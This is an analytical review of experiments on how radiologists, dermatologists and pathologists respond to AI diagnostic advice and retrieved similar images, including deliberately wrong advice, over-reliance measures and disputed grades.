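The second study can't show that the researchers solved the problem of reinforcement, because they removed the difficult masses from both the test set and the archive. They say they expected computer aids to have no effect or a harmful one on such masses. They also warn that the benefit could be much smaller among ordinary patients, but add that the readers' high scores without similar images left little room for improvement.

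Nakayama's dissertation (2010), *Studies on Computerized Analysis of Clustered Microcalcifications on Mammograms for Diagnosis Aid*, gives an idea of how many cases such a clean-up can remove. Three breast radiologists rated 560 clusters of microcalcifications, specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer, without knowing the diagnoses. Nakayama then removed the benign clusters with an average rating above 0.6 and the malignant ones with an average below 0.4. That eliminated 59 of the 346 benign clusters and 41 of the 214 malignant ones. Nearly one cancer in five had looked more benign than malignant to the specialists. All of these patients had had biopsies, so the share may be different among women who come for screening.

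Similar images helped much more in a test on 40 of the remaining clusters than they had for masses. Eight radiologists viewed four benign and four malignant images for each cluster, and their average AUC rose from 0.692 to 0.790. All eight improved, and the specialists gained about as much as the trainees. The clusters were harder than Muramatsu's masses, which left more room for improvement. When Nakayama excluded the five most obvious clusters, the average AUC rose slightly more, from 0.623 to 0.741.

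The software proposed eight benign and eight malignant clusters for each test case, and a radiologist then picked the four closest of each without knowing which group was which. This radiologist was also one of the eight readers. The study is good evidence that well-chosen images can help with moderately difficult cases, but weaker evidence about how well a fully automatic search would work.

Harmful changes appear rarer here as well, but Nakayama counted them differently. The dissertation averages the change in each cluster's rating over all eight readers. By that measure, ratings moved more than 0.05 in the right direction for 15 clusters and in the wrong direction for 2. Averaging hides cases in which some readers improved and others got worse. In the worst benign case, the average rating rose from 0.270 to 0.354. Four of the five specialists became more suspicious, while the three trainees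 either improved or barely changed their ratings.

Nakayama suspects that some readers of this case saw a closer resemblance to a few of the malignant images. The three radiologists had given the misleading images middling ratings of 0.4 to 0.6, and Nakayama concludes that the archive should exclude these too. But each removal of atypical cases would make the archive less representative of the patients who come to a clinic, some of whom will have atypical cancers.

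For that patient, a cleaned archive may be worse than the original. Cleaning removes smooth, round cancers, which are the ones most similar to the patient's own. The four cancers on display will then look less like the patient's mass than before, and the benign images will seem an even better match. Cleaning probably reduces false alarms over typical benign masses but increases false reassurance over atypical cancers. Neither Muramatsu nor Nakayama measured this trade-off, which would require testing the same difficult cases with both versions of the archive.

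Nakayama defends the exclusions by arguing that no computer aid could yet help with such lesions. Doctors would treat a malignant-looking benign lesion as cancer anyway, and a later examination might catch a benign-looking cancer. Following up every benign-looking lesion would mean many unnecessary examinations. That is a reasonable argument about screening policy, but benign-looking cancers can delay diagnosis and treatment. AuntMinnieEurope's *Watch out for 'false friends' in breast imaging* reports this warning from radiologists in Madrid and gives medullary carcinoma as an example. A radiologist who has just seen a benign-looking cancer in the archive has a reason to hesitate before judging a similar lesion benign.

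### When readers can count the labels

Most retrieval systems don't fix the number of benign and malignant images in advance. In *Retrieval of Reference Cases* (Muramatsu, Endo and colleagues, 2013), the software returned the five most similar masses for each of two views, and these tended to help when most of them shared the patient's true class on both views. The labels in such a display carry information, so a reader can follow the majority without comparing any images. The retrieved cases then work much like AI advice, even though the software hasn't stated a diagnosis.

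In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023), a later study from Zurich, one experienced dermatologist and eight residents each diagnosed 100 magnified photographs of skin growths, choosing among seven categories. At least a day later, they diagnosed the same photographs again, now rotated and shown with the six most similar images the system retrieved and their labels. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. The readers corrected 224 of their 340 wrong answers and changed 20 of their 560 correct answers to wrong ones. They missed 14 of 64 melanomas instead of 21, and mistook other growths for melanoma 81 times instead of 171.

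It isn't clear how much of this came from comparing images. The most common label among the six neighbours was correct about 89% of the time, so a reader who always copied it would have outscored seven of the nine participants. Almost 80% of the photographs showed ordinary moles, so a reader who answered "mole" every time would have scored almost 80%. Most readers had called far too many of the photographs melanoma, and they could have learned how common moles were in the test from seeing so many neighbours labelled as moles.

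If readers mainly use similar images as votes for a diagnosis, showing them probabilities might work better. In 2020, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues compared several forms of AI output in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* and found that stating a probability for each diagnosis helped more than showing similar images.

Gassner and colleagues take the small number of lost answers as a sign that the neighbours don't lead to overconfident mistakes. But 20 out of 560 mainly reflects how seldom the neighbours were wrong. In 12 of the 20, the reader had switched to an incorrect majority label. The rate at which misleading neighbours do harm is those 12 divided by the number of readings in which the majority was wrong and the reader had started out right. The study doesn't give that number, but the majority was wrong in fewer than 100 of the 900 readings. Even if readers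 had started out right in all of those, the rate would be about 12%, and if they had started out right in only 40, it would be 30%.

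## Experiments that pair example images with right and wrong AI advice

In the Zurich skin study, most of the neighbours' labels were right, so there were few chances to see how misleading labels affect clinicians. Several experiments have avoided this problem by deciding in advance when the AI's advice would be wrong. They gave physicians a stated diagnosis together with example images of it. Because every example was labelled with the diagnosis the AI gave, the examples could expose an error only if they looked different from the patient's image.

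### A box or an example

*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, summarises an experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues. They recruited 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were residents. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with a short clinical history. After opening an X-ray, the physician saw a diagnosis from ChestAId, supposedly an AI assistant about as good as an expert, but radiologists had written the advice beforehand. Each physician got correct advice on six X-rays and incorrect advice on two, chosen at random.

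Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw an X-ray of another patient with the advised diagnosis, and text saying that the AI had found the two images similar. Three radiologists had prepared the boxes and the examples. ChestAId also showed a confidence level, from 65% to 94%. High confidence came with a tight box or a classic example, and lower confidence with a looser box or a subtler example. Physicians could accept, edit or reject the advice.

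When the AI advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with example images. When it was incorrect, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with example images.

When the AI's advice was correct, physicians did better with boxes than with example images on seven of the eight X-rays. The gap was widest for a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians identified with a box and 46% with an example. A box shows the physician where to look, but with an example of another patient's fracture, the physician still has to find the one on the current X-ray.

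This pattern did not appear when the advice was incorrect. Physicians shown an example did better on four X-rays, and those shown a box did better on four others. When ChestAId labeled one normal X-ray as pneumonia, 39% of physicians shown an example and 21% of those shown a box correctly called it normal. When it labeled the rib fracture as a lung nodule, only 2 of 31 physicians shown an example identified the fracture, compared with 6 of 27 shown a box.

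The same eight X-rays came with correct advice for some physicians and incorrect advice for others, so the drop in accuracy with examples, from 85% to 26%, was due to the advice rather than harder cases. But the researchers did not record a diagnosis before the advice appeared, and no group worked without it. The difference could be nearly all harm from incorrect advice if physicians would have scored 80% on their own, or nearly all benefit from correct advice if they would have scored 30%. No group saw advice without an explanation either, so it is unclear whether the examples lowered accuracy or the boxes raised it.

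### Quick agreement as a measure of trust

The researchers also wanted to know whether physicians had checked the advice before following it. They used a measure they called "simple trust", which they describe as reliance without verification:

simple trust = percentage agreement with the advice ÷ seconds spent considering it

A physician who fully adopts the advice after 10 seconds gets a simple trust score of 10, and one who takes 25 seconds gets a 4. Rejecting the advice gives a negative score, and faster rejections score lower. Simple trust was 1.3 points higher with boxes than with examples, and the difference was about the same for correct and incorrect advice. The researchers conclude that boxes may encourage physicians to accept good advice but also make them more likely to follow bad advice.

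This measure is only a rough guide to verification. The physicians had already looked at the X-ray, so someone who had reached the same diagnosis could agree at once without being careless. An example is also a second image, which takes time to view even if the physician doesn't compare it closely with the first. Physicians spent an average of about 19 seconds on advice with a box and 23 seconds on advice with an example. If every physician had fully agreed after exactly those times, the scores would be 5.3 and 4.3, so viewing time alone could explain much of the difference.

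Physicians spent 22.7 seconds on average when the advice was correct and 23.5 seconds when it was incorrect. The small difference suggests that not many of them noticed that the example didn't fit the patient and stopped to think, which should have taken noticeably longer.

Radiologists sensed that something was wrong with the incorrect advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated it 1.2 points less useful than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Participants gave these ratings after their final diagnosis, so the ratings don't show whether the doubts arose early enough to help them diagnose correctly.

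RSNA presents over-reliance mainly as a danger of boxes drawn on the image. The accuracy figures don't support much of a distinction between boxes and example images, since physicians who saw examples also gave a wrong diagnosis about three quarters of the time when the AI's advice was incorrect.

### How often the AI would have to be wrong

Examples had an advantage of 2.5 percentage points over boxes when the advice was incorrect, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Only a quarter of the advice was incorrect, which left 238 readings with examples and 191 with boxes. If these readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 points in favour of boxes to 11 points in favour of examples. An experiment would need roughly 4,700 such readings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.5 points. The researchers acknowledge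 that this part of their experiment may have been too small.

Even if the 2.5-point advantage is real, it is small compared with what examples lose when the advice is correct. Let w be the share of advice that is wrong. Boxes gain 7.5 points on the correct advice and lose 2.5 points on the rest, so the two types of explanation break even when:

7.5 × (1 − w) = 2.5 × w, which gives w = 0.75

On these figures, physicians would make fewer mistakes with examples than with boxes only if the AI were wrong more than three quarters of the time. At the AI error rate used in the experiment, 25%, they would be right 75.5% of the time with boxes and 70.5% with examples. If the true advantage of examples were 11 points, the highest value in the confidence interval, the AI would still have to be wrong about 40% of the time.

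The calculation assumes that how often the AI was wrong would not change how physicians react to its advice. In practice they would probably stop trusting an AI that was usually wrong, and the difference between boxes and examples would then matter less. The calculation also counts all wrong diagnoses equally, although missing a collapsed lung is usually more serious than missing a cracked rib.

Experienced radiologists provided the boxes in this experiment, whereas an AI might point to the wrong place. Pointing to part of an image may therefore not always work better than showing examples.

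### Four examples and a comparison without AI

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) included the comparison missing from the ChestAId experiment. In the study, 69 physicians, including 25 radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays by choosing from 14 options. Each physician read three X-rays in each of four ways: without AI, with an AI diagnosis alone, with an AI diagnosis and a heat map of the areas that influenced it, and with an AI diagnosis and four examples of the predicted condition.

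The researchers call the last of these "2-factor retrieval" because it involves two checks. The AI has to retrieve the correct images, and the physician has to recognise the patient's condition in them. The first check adds little protection, because the AI can retrieve good examples of a wrong diagnosis.

The advice came from a real neural network, published in 2017 with the collection of X-rays. The researchers deliberately kept the network's accuracy low, choosing X-rays so that it was right on two thirds of them. The last column of the table below combines the results for right and wrong advice in that proportion.

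| What the physician saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |
| Advice and a heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Advice alone | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |

Solomon and colleagues report that physicians shown examples had the highest "overall" accuracy, 70%, but that figure covers only the X-rays on which the AI was right. Across all the X-rays, their accuracy was about 55%, still the highest of the four conditions but only about 3 percentage points higher than with advice alone.

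The advantage of examples over plain advice may be due to chance. When the AI was right, the 95% confidence interval was 57 to 81% with examples and 51 to 76% with advice alone. The effect of correct versus incorrect advice also did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Still, the results give no sign that examples make physicians reject correct advice. In the ChestAId experiment, the boxes probably raised accuracy more than the examples lowered it.

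Examples also did slightly better than heat maps here, although they had done worse than boxes. One likely reason is that a heat map from a 2017 network is a much poorer guide than a box drawn by a radiologist. Heat maps seemed to hinder radiologists in particular. When the AI was right, radiologists' accuracy was about 50% with heat maps, 60% with advice alone and 65% with examples.

Even when the AI gave the right diagnosis and four examples, the physicians answered incorrectly 31% of the time. Following the AI on every X-ray would have given them an accuracy of 67%. They could not have known that in advance, but they under-relied on the AI for this set of X-rays.

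### Why the unaided figure matters

The AI gave wrong advice on X-rays that physicians also found hard. Physicians without AI were right on only 24% of those X-rays (bottom row of the table). Physicians with examples were right 69% of the time when the AI was right and 27% when it was wrong, but this gap is not strong evidence of over-reliance because the cases the AI got wrong were also harder for physicians.

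Images that AI misclassifies often seem to be hard for clinicians too. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) tested dermatologists on magnified photographs of skin growths. They were right 66.2% of the time on a control set, but much less often on photographs that neural networks had misclassified, where they also agreed less with one another. The researchers think labelling errors are unlikely to explain the result. In the X-ray experiment, a few wrong labels in the public collection could have contributed, because a physician's correct answer would then count as a mistake.

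Solomon and colleagues mention the difficulty of the cases, but they write both that physicians are "overly trusting of AI predictions" and that physicians fall back on their own expertise when the AI is wrong. These interpretations conflict, and the results don't establish either one.

Accuracy was no lower with wrong advice than without AI, but the wrong advice may still have influenced physicians, because answers can change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a physician would have mistaken a mass for pneumonia. The AI wrongly labels the finding as fluid around the lung and shows four examples of it, and the physician changes the answer to fluid. Both answers are wrong, so the physician's accuracy is unaffected, but the change could matter to the patient if the two mistakes lead to different treatment.

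Wrong advice could also lower accuracy by at most 24 points, however much physicians trusted it, because they got only 24% of the cases right without AI. The figures are imprecise too, because the AI was wrong on only eight of the 24 X-rays, and each condition had about 69 readings of those eight. The results are compatible with a true loss of 10 points.

A better test of over-reliance is to count how often physicians give the same wrong answer as the AI, with and without seeing it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports such a test, though without example images. When physicians saw an incorrect suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In another group, where the AI ran in the background without showing physicians its suggestions, their first diagnosis still matched the AI's wrong one in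 19 of 47 consultations (40%).

With only the first group, researchers might have attributed all 29 matching mistakes to over-reliance. The comparison suggests that physicians would have made most of them anyway. The difference of about 16 points could be harm from the suggestions, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians, half of whom trusted false AI diagnoses across all the types of explanation tested. Here too, we can't tell how much harm the AI did without knowing how many of these physicians would have reached the same false diagnoses on their own.

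A sequential design, like that of the QuantX study, also shows how clinicians perform without AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists diagnosed 24 cases before and after seeing AI advice. Their accuracy rose by 3% when the advice was correct and fell by 7% when it was incorrect. Because they diagnosed the same cases both times, case difficulty can't explain the fall.

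These changes are much smaller than the 59-point gap between correct and incorrect advice in the ChestAId experiment with examples. The tasks differed, but giving an answer first may also have made the dermatologists reluctant to change it. If so, asking for a first answer makes harmful changes rarer than showing the advice from the start does.

### True explanations of wrong diagnoses

An explanation can be accurate and still support the wrong diagnosis. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested this with written explanations and heat maps instead of examples. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to each judge AI advice on 80 chest X-rays. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

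When the advice was wrong but the written explanation was relatively accurate, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. For example, an AI might correctly describe a hazy area in the lower lung but wrongly attribute it to bleeding. A reader who checks the description will find the hazy area and may then accept the diagnosis.

Participants also did worse when a good heat map accompanied wrong advice or a poor one accompanied correct advice. Combining text with a heat map worked best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. Participants liked written explanations most and heat maps least, so their preferences did not reliably indicate which explanations helped them catch errors.

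Later work found that written explanations could also do more harm than good. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly raise it compared with no explanation.

Label-matched examples could mislead in the same way. A physician who checks whether four example X-rays show pneumonia will find that they do, even if the patient has something else.

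### Good and poor examples of skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing retrieval itself, because its examples varied in quality. It tested AI advice on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Each person saw the predicted diagnosis with one of four additions: a confidence level, a heat map, three similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

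The software searched its training images by distance but displayed only cases with the predicted diagnosis. Two of the three cases shown matched the patient's skin tone. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* aptly describes the method as providing "similar images to reinforce its prediction". The researchers call it content-based image retrieval (CBIR), although the examples were also filtered by diagnosis.

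Members of the public had to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, and the AI's advice was incorrect for two of them. Example images seemed to make them follow the AI slightly more often. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 10.9 points with examples and 8.6 points with only the diagnosis and confidence level. Incorrect advice lowered it by 17.0 and 14.6 points, respectively. Neither difference between the two versions was significant. Written explanations had the largest effects, raising accuracy by 13.4 points when the advice was correct and lowering it by 21.1 points when it was incorrect.

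Three dermatologists also rated how accurate and informative the explanations were, including the sets of similar images. In the researchers' statistical model, members of the public who got incorrect advice did about 7 points worse with poor examples than with good ones, though this could easily be chance (the relevant interaction had a p-value of 0.10). If people had compared the images carefully, poor examples should have made them more suspicious of incorrect advice. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that untrained people notice a bad match.

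The physicians had a harder task, typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Most photographs showed one of four conditions, including eczema and the rash of Lyme disease. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Advice raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. Physicians gained 21.0 points with examples and 25.8 with just the diagnosis and confidence level, but this difference was not significant either.

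Incorrect advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that they resisted the AI's mistakes. That may be true, but the physicians' unaided accuracy was so low that it could hardly have fallen. If a physician replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, their accuracy would stay the same, just as if they had ignored the AI.

The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right. This measure has the same problem. A physician who ignored the advice and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly would have a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing two photographs on which the AI was wrong. That physician would then count as deferential.

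It also makes less skilled people look more deferential, because they miss more cases on their own. The researchers found more deference among medical students than among physicians, and lower initial accuracy among deferential participants. Both differences could partly reflect skill rather than how people responded to the AI. The results for members of the public are more convincing evidence of over-reliance, because they were right about 70% of the time without AI and much less often when its advice was wrong.

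### Errors in the retrieved cases themselves

In all the experiments with example images, the error was in the AI's advice. The examples were correctly labelled, or at least the researchers intended them to be. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have planted errors in the retrieved cases, for instance by changing a case's label or replacing good matches with scans that merely came from the same machine.

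The results for wrong advice may not carry over to errors in the archive's labels. If an AI wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and shows genuine examples of it, careful comparison should help the physician, because the patient's X-ray may look different from the examples. But if the most similar case in the archive has the same disease as the patient and is labelled incorrectly, closer comparison will make the two images seem to match better and the wrong label more convincing.

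To test this, researchers could show one group of physicians a query case with correctly labelled neighbours, show a second group the same neighbours with one or more labels changed, and have a third group diagnose the case without help. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the false labels, and comparing the second and third would show whether a faulty search is worse than none. The query cases would have to be ones that physicians usually diagnose correctly on their own, or the physicians would again have little accuracy to lose.

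## Wrong grades and measurements

A clinician can reject an example of pneumonia because the patient's X-ray looks different, but a wrong grade is harder to notice. Grading divides a continuous range, such as how disorderly a tumour's glands have become, into steps, so a tumour near the top of grade 3 looks much like one near the bottom of grade 4. If a search with a grade 4 tumour returns tumours labelled grade 3, the images may match very well while the labels lead the clinician to choose the wrong treatment.

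### Grades that experts dispute

Radiologists who suspect usual interstitial pneumonia sort CT scans into four categories: typical of the disease, probable, indeterminate, and more consistent with another disease. Typical and probable scans differ mainly in whether they show honeycombing. In *Interobserver agreement regarding the Fleischner Society diagnostic criteria for usual interstitial pneumonia* (Westphalen, Torres and colleagues, 2022), four chest radiologists categorised scans from 44 patients. All four chose the same category for 28 of them. On ten of the other 16 scans, they differed only between typical and probable, or only between indeterminate and another disease. On the remaining six, at least one radiologist chose typical or probable while another chose indeterminate or another disease. This kind of disagreement is more important because a patient with the right symptoms and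 a typical or probable scan may not need a surgical lung biopsy.

These counts imply that two of the radiologists, picked at random, would agree on about 78% of the scans. If an archive stored one radiologist's category for each scan, another radiologist would disagree with more than one in five of the labels. A biopsy or the patient's later course can often settle a disagreement about a disease, but no such test can confirm a category that describes how a scan looks, so the archived label remains a judgement.

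The final label can also fail to show that readers disagreed. In *Frequency of imaging phenotypes of pulmonary interstitial fibrosis*, three radiologists and a pulmonologist classified the pattern of lung scarring in 396 cases. All four agreed on 59% of them, but the researchers report a consensus pattern for 94.4%. That includes 36 cases in which two readers saw a non-specific pattern and the other two saw scarring mainly at the lung's edge or around its central airways. The researchers recorded the more specific pattern as the consensus. In an archive, those 36 labels would look the same as the unanimous ones.

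Retrieved scans can look similar to the query and still have a different label. In *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT*, retrieved lung scans averaged 4.37 out of 5 for visual similarity. In a separate test with queries that showed usual interstitial pneumonia, only 86% of the retrieved labels matched, even though the label recorded just whether the pattern was present.

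### Three ways to show the same grades

Suppose a pathologist searches with a tumour and gets five neighbours, graded 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Treatment changes at grade 4. The software could present this result in several ways:

| Display | What the pathologist sees | What the display hides |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Grade 3 | Two of the five neighbours were grade 4 |
| Average | 3.4 | Neighbours graded 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5 would give the same number |
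| Full spread | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | How sure the experts were of each grade |

The majority grade among the neighbours may be weak evidence. Suppose the patient's tumour is either grade 3 or grade 4, and a neighbour's label matches the true grade only 60% of the time because the two grades look alike and experts confuse them. Each label multiplies the odds of the grade it names by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, compared with 4 in the earlier example with two diseases. Two of the three grade 3 labels cancel out the two grade 4 labels, and the remaining one makes the odds 1.5 to 1 for grade 3, or 60%. A pathologist who started at 3 to 1 for grade 4 should still favour grade 4, at 2 to 1.

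Even five grade 3 neighbours would give odds of only 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the odds would be lower if one pathologist who tends to grade low had labelled all five.

Averaging grades treats the step from grade 3 to grade 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although grades only give an order. Averages make more sense for measurements, such as a length in millimetres or an age in days. With measurements, researchers can also record how far a clinician moves towards the advice, instead of only whether the answer changed.

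### Estimating a fetus's age from examples

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart. In this study, the participants had to judge by appearance, which they had no training to do. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart: first without the model, then with its estimate, and finally with its estimate and an explanation.

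The model compares parts of the scan with a fixed set of image parts that it learned in training. It weights these similarities to choose one of 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. The explanation highlighted the matching parts, and the instructions described the idea as "this looks like that". This is close to showing similar cases, but the model doesn't search an archive.

The clinicians' mean error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 with the explanations. The second improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The model's own mean error was 9.4 days, so the average clinician would have done better by copying its estimates.

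The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians. With explanations, one clinician's mean error fell by 7.1 days and another's rose by 4.6. Four of the ten did worse than with the estimates alone. One of these four wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates. The share of this clinician's answers that fell within the model's age range dropped from 97% to 69% with explanations, and the mean error rose by 4.4 days. For another clinician, that share rose from 49% to 98%, and the mean error fell by 7.1 days.

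Both results come from how closely the clinicians followed a model that usually performed better than they did. Neither is evidence that explanations helped the clinicians recognise the model's mistakes. An unconvincing explanation can also do harm by leading a clinician to reject good advice.

Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit.

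One participant could not understand why some examples came from fetuses of a completely different age. In this model, one image part could count towards several age ranges, so an example from another age did not necessarily mean that the estimate was wrong. Such a mismatch might be a useful warning with ordinary nearest neighbours, but clinicians would need to know that this model works differently before they could use its examples as a check.

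Confidence rose at each stage, from 3.18 to 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. The last increase was small but statistically significant, although the improvement in accuracy was not significant. Some of that last increase in confidence may have come from seeing the same images for the third time.

### How far to move towards the advice

To measure the model's influence, Nicolson and colleagues used a standard formula called the weight of advice:

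weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the clinician kept their first estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice completely. Suppose a sonographer first estimates an age of 200 days, the model estimates 214, and the sonographer settles on 210. The weight is (210 − 200) ÷ (214 − 200) = 10 ÷ 14, or about 0.71.

If the true age is 203 days, the sonographer's first estimate was off by 3 days and the model's was off by 11. The sonographer then moved towards the model and ended up off by 7 days. Nicolson and colleagues call this over-reliance, which means moving towards a model that was further from the truth than the clinician's first estimate. Under-reliance means not moving towards a model that was closer. They count everything else as appropriate reliance.

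The same three estimates can lead to different verdicts, depending on the true age:

| True age | Sonographer's initial error | Model's error | Sonographer's final error | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 203 days | 3 days | 11 days | 7 days | Over-reliance |
| 206 days | 6 days | 8 days | 4 days | Over-reliance |
| 209 days | 9 days | 5 days | 1 day | Appropriate reliance |

In the second row, the sonographer over-relied on the model but still ended up closer to the truth. The initial estimate was too low and the model's was too high, so settling between them helped. The researchers acknowledge that their definition of over-reliance depends on whether the clinician had reason to change the estimate, not whether the change improved it. The definition also counts a one-day change the same as a change all the way to the model's estimate.

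By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with estimates alone and 69.2% with explanations, which was not a significant change (p = 0.3). With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. However, a clinician who moved towards the model every time would score well without any skill at spotting errors, because the model was usually closer.

The average weight of advice was 0.65 with estimates alone and 0.71 with explanations, again not a significant difference. Whether that is too much depends on how good the advice is. If the clinician's and the model's errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimises the squared error is:

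best weight = clinician's mean squared error ÷ (clinician's mean squared error + model's mean squared error)

The averages and spreads that Nicolson and colleagues report imply mean squared errors of roughly 944 for the clinicians and 296 for the model. The best weight for the model's estimates would then be about 0.76, and higher if the clinicians and the model tended to make the same errors. The clinicians as a group therefore gave the model slightly less than the best weight. But a clinician who gave every estimate a weight of 0.76 would follow the bad ones as closely as the good ones, and catching errors requires giving an estimate less weight when it is wrong.

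### Retrieved scans and agreement between readers

A 2025 study by Park and colleagues, summarised in a review by Spada and colleagues, tested retrieval itself on a graded judgement, the CT categories for usual interstitial pneumonia. The study covered 587 patients and 100 query cases, and nine readers saw the three most similar chest CTs with their categories. Accuracy and agreement between readers improved across levels of experience. The review does not report how many changes were harmful.

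Readers can agree more while becoming less accurate. Suppose a scan is typical of usual interstitial pneumonia, but all three retrieved scans are labelled "probable". Five of the nine readers had chosen "typical" on their own. If all nine now choose "probable", their agreement becomes perfect while their accuracy on that scan drops from 56% to zero. Accuracy improved overall, so this can't have been the usual pattern, but it could have happened on some scans.

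The meaning of accuracy also depends on who decided the correct categories. If the same experts categorise both the archive and the query cases, readers will learn from the retrieved scans where those experts draw the line between typical and probable. They would then score higher even if a different panel would have drawn the line elsewhere. Learning this may be worthwhile in a hospital that wants its radiologists to report consistently, but the higher scores are weaker evidence that readers have become better at finding the right category.

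### Wrong categories without similar cases

Experiments that deliberately include wrong grades have tested AI advice without retrieved cases, so they provide only indirect evidence about retrieval. The best known, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, used BI-RADS, the radiologists' scale for rating how suspicious a mammogram looks. Its main categories run from 1 (normal) to 5 (very likely to be cancer).

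*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with category suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

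As in the ChestAId experiment, these figures can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the benefit of good advice. Experience made little difference when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the right category, but they still missed it more than half the time.

The results may not carry over to ultrasound. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions while they were scanning. Nicolson and colleagues used stored images and did not add errors to the model's output.

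Scoring can also hide small shifts in grade. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment with residents that combined BI-RADS 1 with 2, and 4 with 5, because each pair has similar consequences for the patient. A resident who moved from a correct 4 to a 5 would still count as accurate, while one who moved from a correct 3 to a 4 would not. This is a sensible way to judge the effect on patients, but it undercounts how often advice changes a grade.

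AI advice can change a clinician's confidence even when the grade stays the same. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why residents revised their readings after seeing AI output. Their reasons for changing the category were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their own judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. The researchers suggest that this may be passive reassurance, since the resident may not have looked at the image again. It could also make a resident more certain of a wrong category.

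### Tumour cell percentages

Pathologists often have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests don't work reliably below a certain percentage. If they overestimate, a test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported an experiment on this task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same data further, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

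In the experiment, 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage in 20 images. Two weeks later, they estimated it again with a real AI's prediction on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. For half of the images in each round, participants had only ten seconds.

With AI, the mean error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted readings, participants switched to the AI's side of this threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these readings and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38.

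The AI improved the average estimate, even though more of these switches did harm than good. Both can be true because most improvements don't cross a threshold. If the true figure is 70%, moving from 50% to 65% removes 15 points of error but doesn't change whether the sample qualifies for the test. If the true figure is 22%, moving from 20% to 30% adds only 6 points of error but makes an unsuitable sample appear suitable.

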